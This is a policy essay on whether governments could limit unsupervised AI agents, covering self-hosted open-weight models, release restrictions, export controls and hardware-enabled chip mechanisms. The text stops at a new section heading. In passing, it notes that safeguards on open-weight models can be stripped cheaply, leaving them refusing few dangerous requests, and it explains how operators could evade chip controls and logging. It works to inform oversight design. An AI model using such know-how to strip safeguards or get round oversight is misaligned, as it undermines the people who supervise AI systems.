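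The last figure is weak evidence of regular use, because a company could qualify if one engineer had tried the program once. It should still concern regulators, since an employee can install Ollama without the company buying anything. The total number of tokens also suggests fairly light use. If "trillions" means between two and nine trillion, the average is 200,000 to 900,000 tokens a day for each monthly user. One gaming PC can produce about 13 million a day, so few of these users can be running an agent around the clock. Some of the tokens come from Ollama's own servers rather than private machines, because Ollama also sells access to models it hosts.

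The word "local" causes similar confusion with agent programs. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, use a browser and answer messages, but the model that chooses its actions may run elsewhere. A user can connect OpenClaw to a closed model, a hosted open-weight model, or a model on the same computer. In the first two cases, a provider still receives the text of each step and can cut off the agent's access to the model.

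OpenClaw users have good reasons to connect it to a hosted model. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and the models that fit on an ordinary PC make more mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *Setting up OpenClaw isn't as straightforward*, also found that running it with a local model on modest hardware was harder than online advice suggests. Most OpenClaw users probably call a hosted model, but no public count separates them from those who run a local one. Interconnects calls local and personal agents "a sort of dark matter" in the market for open models, meaning that they could have a large influence but most people who follow the market ignore them.

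### How much agent work is truly self-hosted

Nobody has published a measurement of the share of model usage that runs locally. A very rough estimate can start from Ollama, the only local program covered here with a published volume. Its two to nine trillion tokens a day come to 60 to 270 trillion a month, equal to 2% to 9% of Menlo's figure of 2,900 trillion for open-weight models. Open-weight models handle 19% of the usage that Menlo counts, so Ollama's volume would equal roughly 0.4% to 1.8% of the total for open and closed models together.

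The true share for agents could easily be several times higher or lower. Ollama's total includes ordinary chat and the models on its own servers, which inflates the estimate. But it leaves out companies that run large servers with other software, such as vLLM, and a few of those could outweigh millions of hobbyists. Menlo's total is also questionable, as the comparison with Fireworks shows. And tokens are a poor measure of work, because a small model may use far more of them than a better model would on the same task.

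The available evidence suggests that self-hosted agents probably do a few per cent of all agent work today at most. A better figure would require asking companies and individuals directly, and some would struggle to answer. In VentureBeat's survey, 27% of responding companies could not say with confidence which of their models had open weights.

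## Why governments promote open weights, and whether release could be restricted

The United States, China and the European Union all encourage developers to release model weights openly, for reasons that have little to do with delegation. If self-hosted agents do only a few per cent of agent work today, a government that wanted to limit delegation might try to keep that share small by stopping developers from publishing more weights. This would affect only models that have not yet been published.

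### What states gain from open weights

One gain from open weights is influence over what other people build. Developers earn nothing directly from a download, but companies that adapt their products to one family of models tend to choose its next version too. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, argues that open models could become global standards in business and research and so have geostrategic value. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer and asks the federal government to create supportive conditions for open models.

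China has a similar policy. In a joint report, the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quote an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' findings.

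The committees' chairmen fear that American companies will come to depend on these Chinese models as phone carriers once depended on Huawei's equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also expects such dependence to give Beijing leverage. The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because a saved copy of Alibaba's Qwen keeps working whatever Beijing decides, and a company depends on China only for later versions. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

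Open weights also make countries less dependent on foreign providers. The day after the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 in June, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen.

European programmes have the same aim. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. The EU also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages. Its budget of about €37 million is small for this kind of work, so for now Europe's independence depends largely on weights developed elsewhere.

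The third gain is cheap adoption, since a firm that downloads a model pays only for computing. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets include agents but do not specify how closely people should supervise them.

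### The American exemption for open models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials described the testing framework to the leading AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models and asks companies to voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open-weight model might still face review later if its abilities jumped.

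These accounts rely on unnamed people, and outsiders cannot check them against the framework's text. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the White House has refused to hand over the seven-page document in a lawsuit over access to government records.

The exemption is odd because a test before release is most useful when the release can't be undone, as with open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models were less capable, which is the likely reason for the exemption. That reason weakened in September, when an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held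 back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. Even without the exemption, the framework would not have covered Z.AI, because it applies only to American companies.

Congress has also moved towards promoting open models. On 27 August, Representative Gabe Evans introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American ones. The department would identify barriers to adoption and work with American companies (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would also publicise the risks of Chinese models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill passed a subcommittee, an early step, on 1 September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House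 floor by mid-September.

### Washington's debate over Chinese models

The exemption and the bill favour American open models. Washington spent the second half of 2026 arguing over whether to restrict Chinese ones.

In July, as Moonshot's Kimi models gained users, US officials considered procurement rules and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had examined a harsher option the year before, adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on that list. But the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not the weights they download from it. Z.AI is already listed under its older name, Zhipu, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.2 model.

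Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in support of open weights that month. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of the signatories sells access to a leading closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Both groups have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, while those three lose customers to open models.

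The White House was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). By November, officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The House committees published their report two days later. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), but they do not propose a general ban.

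On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The US government had not imposed a general ban then, so most American companies could still use Chinese models.

A ban would probably change what large companies do. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through approved American service providers, and both Airbnb and those providers would have to comply. The ban would be much harder to enforce on copies on private machines. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States. That ban affected existing users too, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model can go on processing insurance claims without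 them.

### Testing and staging before release

A release restriction has to work before publication. The most direct version is a compulsory test. The developer gives a government or independent tester access to the model, the tester measures what it can do, and a regulator may delay or forbid publication if the results exceed a set threshold. For open weights, the tester would first have to remove the model's safeguards, because users can. The House committees put the cost of doing this to Z.AI's newest model at about $4,400. Removing the safeguards cut the share of dangerous requests that the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

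The EU AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models for serious risks, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Car recalls work because manufacturers can find most of the owners. The developer of a published model has no list of the people who hold copies, and they may not want to give them up.

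Staged release is a less restrictive method. OpenAI used it in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Today a developer might offer a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. It could withdraw the model only until it published them.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using staged release to increase the supply of open models. Leading American developers want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, they would get it in exchange for publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. If this worked, dangerous models might come out later, while models suited to office work would become more common.

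Tests for dangerous abilities are poorly suited to limiting delegation because they check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model can pass them and still replace an insurer's clerks. To support a limit on delegation, a regulator would have to block the release of models because they do ordinary work well without supervision, which is the main thing customers want from them. Many such models are already public, and later tests would not affect them.

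### Export controls and download sites

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department tried to control exports of weights directly. Its rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to capture only very large models. The rule left out open-weight models because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The open weight paradox*). In May 2025, the department began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Just Security points to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

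Extending such a rule to open weights would be difficult. An export licence can limit which foreign customers a company serves, but a public download has no customer list. The government would have to forbid publication, which may conflict with the free-speech protections of the US Constitution. The law is less settled than *The open weight paradox* suggests when it states that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected expression. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, on the grounds that the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights are even harder to defend as expression, because nobody can read billions of numbers as they would read a program.

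Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is access to American closed models. Many developers use distillation, which means training new models on the answers of stronger ones, and US agencies believe that leading Chinese developers have done this on an industrial scale without permission. Anthropic introduced measures in October that make distillation harder, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the House committees believe, these measures could delay future open-weight models. Restrictions on chips might also delay them.

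A government could also pressure the websites that host downloads. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to remove a model. New users would then need another source, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other without a central server. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them on BitTorrent within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop people from sharing them. An insurer's lawyers would probably object to software from an anonymous file-sharing link, but an individual who wants to avoid a limit may not mind.

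### Why one releasing country is enough

Weights published in one country are soon available almost everywhere, so what matters is the best model that any country allows its developers to publish. In terms of capability lag:

lag of the best open-weight model in the world = smallest lag among the countries that allow release

By Raschka's figures for 3 December, a United States ban on open release would have left the world's open-weight lag at 93 days, because the leading open-weight model was Chinese. A Chinese ban would have raised the lag to 177 days, that of the best American open-weight model. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, this increase of less than three months means the best open-weight model would handle tasks about 60% as long as it could without the ban. The loss would be noticeable, but an insurer could still automate simple claims.

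An agreement between the two countries would do more. Smaller developers could continue, but some of them depend on the large releases, as Rio's use of Qwen shows. If all new releases stopped and the length of tasks that closed models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Self-hosted agents could still do today's work, but they would fall behind on harder tasks, and an operator would give up more by avoiding a provider. This could matter a good deal, because the argument for limits on delegation rests on competition.

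Such an agreement looks unlikely while both governments are trying to win users for their own models. China could still reduce its releases for other reasons. The House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Users can ignore a licence more easily than they can obtain an unreleased model, but large companies usually comply with licence terms.

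### The case for holding back dangerous models, and the case against

The main argument for withholding models above a danger threshold is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a regulator that waits too long can still approve the model later. Delay also gives software companies time to find and repair flaws with closed models before attackers have equally good tools. Attackers may already be using open models. In late September and early October, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CNAS argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. A model six months behind can still be dangerous if the leading models crossed the threshold a year ago.

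This policy would not restrict most open-weight models, which is the best argument against the claim that it would end open AI. However, more models would exceed any fixed threshold as the technology improved.

Defenders of open weights have a strong economic argument. Any company with servers can offer a published model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. If only a few companies controlled the best models, they could charge more and decide which businesses to serve. Self-hosting also keeps patients' or clients' records private.

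The political argument for open weights is that a government that can shut down a provider with a letter can also press it to refuse service to journalists or opposition parties, or to report what they ask. The government has much less power over a model they run on their own computers. An authority that decides which models people may publish would have some of the same power, even if it blocked only dangerous models at first. People worried about gradual disempowerment may be divided over open weights, which spread control of AI among more people but also make it easier for those people to stop relying on human workers.

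Much of the dispute depends on how much harm one user can do. The case for withholding weights seems strongest for models that could help a single person cause a disaster. It is much weaker for a model whose main risk is that many firms will use it to replace staff, because a release ban would also take the model away from supervised users.

### Promoting the tool while limiting its use

A state can promote open-weight models and still limit delegation, just as it can support its car industry and set speed limits. China already combines promotion with regulation. Its developers can publish weights for the whole world, while its 2023 rules on generative AI impose duties on companies that offer services to the Chinese public. But the rules exempt organisations that use the technology internally, and a limit on delegation would have to cover that kind of private use.

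Most of what governments want from open weights does not require self-hosting. American models would gain market share if foreign companies used them through local hosts. A European hospital could avoid dependence on an American provider by using a European host, and competition between hosts would keep prices low. In each case, the host could still keep records and stop an agent. Policies that encourage people to run models on their own machines, such as subsidies for private servers, do conflict with limits on delegation, but a government could make its support conditional on keeping logs.

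The political conflict may be harder to resolve. Ministries with adoption targets will not welcome a rule that makes agents slower or more expensive. An official who must report 90% adoption has little reason to ask whether anyone checks the agents' decisions. A government that promotes its models abroad may also hesitate to require costly supervision at home if its rivals do not.

Some of the measures aimed at China could nevertheless help enforce a limit. The House committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. DoorDash told them that it had approved 25 Chinese model families for uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. An inspector could use a similar list to find which firms run their own models, but the list would depend on honest reporting. Anysphere built the main model in its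 coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified it.

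## Whether chips already sold can be made to restrict AI use

A downloaded model needs a chip to run. Anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes, but only a few factories can make advanced chips, so some researchers want to put the controls in the chips. They call such a control a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device) that reports on or restricts how the owner uses the chip.

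Two studies from early 2024, by the American think tanks CNAS and RAND, set out most of the ideas. CNAS argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that manufacturers could build on security features already common in phones and other devices. RAND worked out two mechanisms in more detail, licences that expire and limits on linking chips together. Both studies were mainly concerned with export controls on chips that might reach China. A limit on delegation would require more of the hardware, because it would have to reach a server that sits in an insurer's own office and may have been bought years ago.

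### The main proposals and what they need from a chip

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A server in a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the timing puts a ceiling on the distance:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

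A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from it, and checks from several servers narrow the area further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits this method to a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne. The chip needs a network connection during the check and a protected key so that another machine can't answer in its place, but it doesn't need its own clock. Location checks could expose smuggled chips, but they wouldn't detect an insurer breaking a limit on AI delegation on its own premises.

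An expiring licence is a file, signed by a regulator or manufacturer, that a chip needs to work normally. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no network contact between renewals. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one. The chip must run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, since otherwise the owner could install a version without the check. It also needs a clock that the owner can't reset, or a counter of the work it has done.

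*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed agents, combines an expiry date with a budget. An authority occasionally sets and signs the budget, and the chip enforces it offline for every piece of work. The budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations, tokens or running time. Judgments about whether the work is harmful have to be made off the chip.

This is a serious problem for a limit on delegation. An agent processing a thousand insurance claims uses about as many tokens whether or not a clerk checks its decisions afterwards, so no budget could restrict only the insurers that skip the check. A budget could cap the total amount of AI work in an economy, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but it would restrict supervised work just as much as unsupervised work.

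Licences may be more useful as leverage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a chip's owner could renew its licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner followed the rules. A regulator could then stop an insurer's private server by declining to renew its licence, much as a provider can close an account.

RAND's other mechanism, the "fixed set", lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with designated chips, such as those in the same server. Each chip needs a key to identify itself and signed firmware to block high-speed connections to others, but it doesn't need a clock or outside contact. This would make it hard to assemble a large training cluster from chips bought in small lots. It would hardly affect self-hosting, because GLM-5.2 runs on one eight-chip server and smaller models run on a single card.

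Signed records, also called attestation, come closest to what an inspector would want. The chip measures what it runs and signs the result with its protected key, so an auditor can detect any later change. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, already has counters for its operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites RAND's view that manufacturers could adapt these counters and add logic to cap them at a licensed maximum. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the chip can prove how it is configured.

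Signed records could help with an insurer that edits its own logs. If the agent's scaffolding also ran in a trusted execution environment, a record could show that the insurer used an approved version with the pause for human approval still in place, though not that the clerk who clicked "approve" had read the claim. The scaffolding mostly runs on a server's ordinary processor, which helps because most trusted execution environments are still on such processors, according to *The open weight paradox*.

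The most ambitious design combines several of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, with access to all the data and instructions that go in and out. It could check the chip's work against a set of rules and report only whether the owner had complied, without revealing the data. Petrie and Aarne want the rules to be updatable if enough of the agreed parties approve. For guarantees about future use, they also want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently if someone tries to break in.

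Nobody sells such a device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the rest of the decade. That date now looks very optimistic.

### Which existing devices could be changed

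*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that location checks and expiring licences do not exist on current hardware and can be added later only if a chip already has suitable firmware. But CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, notes that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, and argues that adding location would take minimal technical change. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

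The two positions are compatible because they concern different owners. Software alone can report on a chip whose owner agrees to run it, but restricting an owner who does not agree requires a control the owner cannot remove.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to make chips restrict AI use. Building the mechanism into the chip is the most secure, but it can't be done for chips already sold. A technician could add a separate device to an existing server, for example by replacing its network card, but would have to open every server, and the device would be easier to detach than a built-in one. New firmware would be quicker, but chips with the right protections accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so Nvidia or one of its suppliers would have to help. Software on the server's ordinary processor is the easiest option for outsiders to write, but also the easiest for an owner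 to replace.

Nvidia could perhaps write licensing firmware for data-centre chips that it sold years ago. The owners would still have to install it, because a chip in an insurer's basement keeps its old firmware until the insurer updates it, unlike a hosted model such as Fable 5, which its provider can update. A law could order owners to update, and the large cloud companies, which own most of these chips, would presumably obey. An insurer that could lose its licence probably would too. Operators who chose self-hosting to avoid a limit would be the least likely to comply.

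Gaming cards are harder to restrict after they are sold, because Nvidia sells them through shops to millions of people and nobody keeps a register of the buyers. In 2021, hoping to leave more cards for gamers, Nvidia built a limiter into a new card, the RTX 3060, that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed the mining by roughly half. Nvidia did not apply the limit to cards it had already sold, and within weeks of the launch it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limiter.

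Ethereum mining was also easy to detect because miners run the same recognisable calculation continuously. AI models are harder to distinguish from games on a gaming card because games now use small neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

Apple is in a stronger position than Nvidia to change devices after sale, because it designs the chip and the operating system and distributes the updates that most of its customers install. In 2025 it began selling a desktop Mac with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough to self-host GLM-5.2 at 4 bits. But Mac owners can run almost any program, including software that runs language models. To restrict AI use, Apple would have to start blocking programs by what they compute, and owners could avoid that for a while by not updating their operating system.

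Phones are the most tightly controlled devices, because most iPhone owners can install only apps that Apple has reviewed. But phones have so little memory that they run only small models. A phone is more likely to show messages from an agent running elsewhere, and restricting the phone would not stop that agent.

### Why running a model is harder to restrict than training one

Most rules and proposals about computing power were designed for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that every existing threshold it reviews is based on training computation and that none covers inference, the running of a finished model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations.

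Training on that scale is very hard to hide. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. If it averages 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or 2.9 million chip-days

To finish training in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, all exchanging data at high speed. The chips alone would draw roughly 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. Inspectors could find such a site from its electricity supply, and a register of chip sales would show who had bought them. The insurer needs only one server to run an unsupervised claims agent. That server might draw 10 kilowatts and could be in any office building.

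A large training run also lasts for months, which gives a regulator time to notice it and intervene. An agent finishes a claim in minutes and starts on the next one, so its decisions have already gone out by the time anyone looks into them.

A chip's computations are weak evidence of how it is being used. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and so do image recognition and much scientific computing. A chip with good counters might be able to distinguish a language model from a weather forecast by their memory use, but distinguishing an agent from a chatbot with many users would be much harder. Neither a chip nor a provider can detect whether a person checks the result.

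Monitoring each inference request also affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run, as Ansari notes. An insurer's requests would contain claimants' medical details. The guarantee processor is supposed to protect privacy by checking the data without passing it on, but it would have little to check under a rule about human review.

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen already have some technology in commercial use. His ratings cover models served by large commercial companies, and they hold only if the company cooperates and its users are not too skilled. He treats models on consumer hardware and self-hosted open-weight models as a gap in coverage.

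### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

If existing chips can't be changed, a government could require the mechanism in new ones and wait. Total computing capacity is growing so fast that the installed base, the chips already sold and in use when the rule begins, would soon be a small part of it. World capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. If that rate continued, every new chip had a working mechanism and no old chip wore out, the installed base's share of capacity after t years would be:

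share = 1 ÷ 2.6^t

That gives 38% after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. These figures depend a lot on the growth rate, and researchers could use several different rates.

| What grows | Growth per year | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| Computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |
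| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The 3.3 figure also comes from Epoch AI. The last row is the most relevant to delegation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models. The index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and communication between chips, because memory often limits an agent's speed. New chips improve faster on this measure, so old ones lose their share of agent work sooner. However, the 4.6 figure covers only one year, so assuming three more years at that rate is a guess.

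Old chips can do as much work as before even as their share of capacity falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of capacity, could produce about 500 million tokens per second. This assumes a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and requests of 128,000 tokens, typical of long agent tasks. At 35 tokens per second each, that would be enough for about 14 million agents at once. The chips could still run that many agents after new ones had reduced their share to 6%.

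The estimate already includes the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI thinks this gives 1.6 to 2 times the output from the same chips, and that most big providers probably already use it. Further software improvements could raise the total. IT-Online reports that updates to one of Nvidia's software libraries made GB200 chips up to five times faster within four months. That figure is Nvidia's own best case, for work that needs quick replies, but the updates did improve chips customers already had.

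If software doubled the output of every chip each year, the installed base would run eight times as many agents after three years. Its share would still be 6%, because new chips would benefit from the software too. Old chips can also run better models as developers fit more ability into the same memory, and owners get this improvement by downloading new weights.

Other gains are available only to people who buy new chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance* tested two generations of Nvidia systems on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Based on the specifications, the newer system should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but it did up to 2.31 times as much. This is mainly because its larger memory can hold an arrangement of the model that does not fit on the older system. An operator who keeps old chips to avoid the mechanism misses this gain, and the disadvantage grows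 with each generation. Since the argument for limits is mostly about competition, making evasion steadily less competitive would be a success.

The calculation assumes that the rule starts immediately, but it could not. Petrie and Aarne think it might take one to four years to add a mechanism to all the leading chip designs. The installed base grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, so a two-year delay would leave 6.8 times as much uncontrolled capacity as there is today. That capacity would remain in use for years.

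By one estimate, chips with a built-in mechanism for restricting use would displace chips without one 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. That estimate covers only the time until leading developers stop using the old chips to build frontier models. Chips too slow for a developer like OpenAI can still run models for other work, such as processing insurance claims. Owners also have reason to keep old chips running, because by Epoch AI's rough estimates, demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold.

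Coverage matters even more than timing. Suppose a fraction c of new capacity has the mechanism. The uncontrolled share after three years is then:

6% + (1 − c) × 94%

If manufacturers of 90% of new capacity complied, about 15% of total capacity would be uncontrolled. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of the world's capacity, and if manufacturers of only 60% of new capacity complied, about 43% of the total would be uncontrolled. Most of that would be new chips from manufacturers that didn't comply, and the uncontrolled share would never fall below 40%. A mechanism would therefore need the agreement of nearly every country that makes AI chips, including China, where Huawei makes its own.

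These figures also leave out most of the hardware that individuals use, such as gaming cards and Macs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and the sales data behind it track the leading AI chips, which are mostly in data centres. A rule for data-centre chips would not cover gaming cards or Macs, even new ones.

### What American law requires of chips

The United States is close to requiring checks on some chips to stop smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

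The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect such diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, the bill was one of three chip proposals due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The three bills had needed only his approval to join the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 5 December, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

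The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would do little to help enforce a limit on AI delegation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central requirement, which gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism is meant to let officials tell whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal, so the rule would not cover an Ohio insurer with a server in Ohio. The department chooses the mechanism, which can be software or even periodic visits by auditors. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, sensibly objects that owners can prepare for an inspection unless it comes at short notice.

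Chip companies have fought even these requirements. In March 2026 their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that its representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

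Nvidia has opposed remote disabling much more firmly. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible back doors in its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a kill switch would sooner or later give hackers and hostile states a way to attack the systems that depend on the chips. He accepted features that the owner controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off.

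The security objection to expiring licences is strong. *Resourced Authority* places the authority in the key that signs the licences. Anyone who stole that key could issue licences to anyone, and a government that held it could shut down a hospital or a newspaper by refusing to renew its licences. Location checks are less dangerous because they only produce a report, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they too would open security holes. Expiring licences could stop an unsupervised agent, but they also carry the most serious risks.

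A second set of rules covers remote use of chips. Export controls on shipments did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going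 to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally removes the January 2025 controls on model weights, which the government had never enforced. The public can comment until 19 January.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits it is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings.

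The rule puts the duty on companies that supply and run data centres, and it requires no new chip features. A government could apply the same approach to delegation by making cloud companies identify customers who rent chips to run agents. But the threshold is far above what a self-hosting firm needs. Eight H100s, enough to run GLM-5.2, are about 1% of it. And if an insurer owns those eight chips, there is no cloud company to identify it.

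## Licensing the people and firms that run agents

If an insurer runs its claims agent on eight chips in its own office, no provider or cloud company can report it. But the insurer is still subject to the law, so a government could require it to get a permit before running any agents. People often call such a permit a licence, which causes confusion because most published models also come with a licence from their developer. The developer's licence is a contract about what people may do with the weights, and it is a much weaker form of control.

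### What a model's licence can forbid

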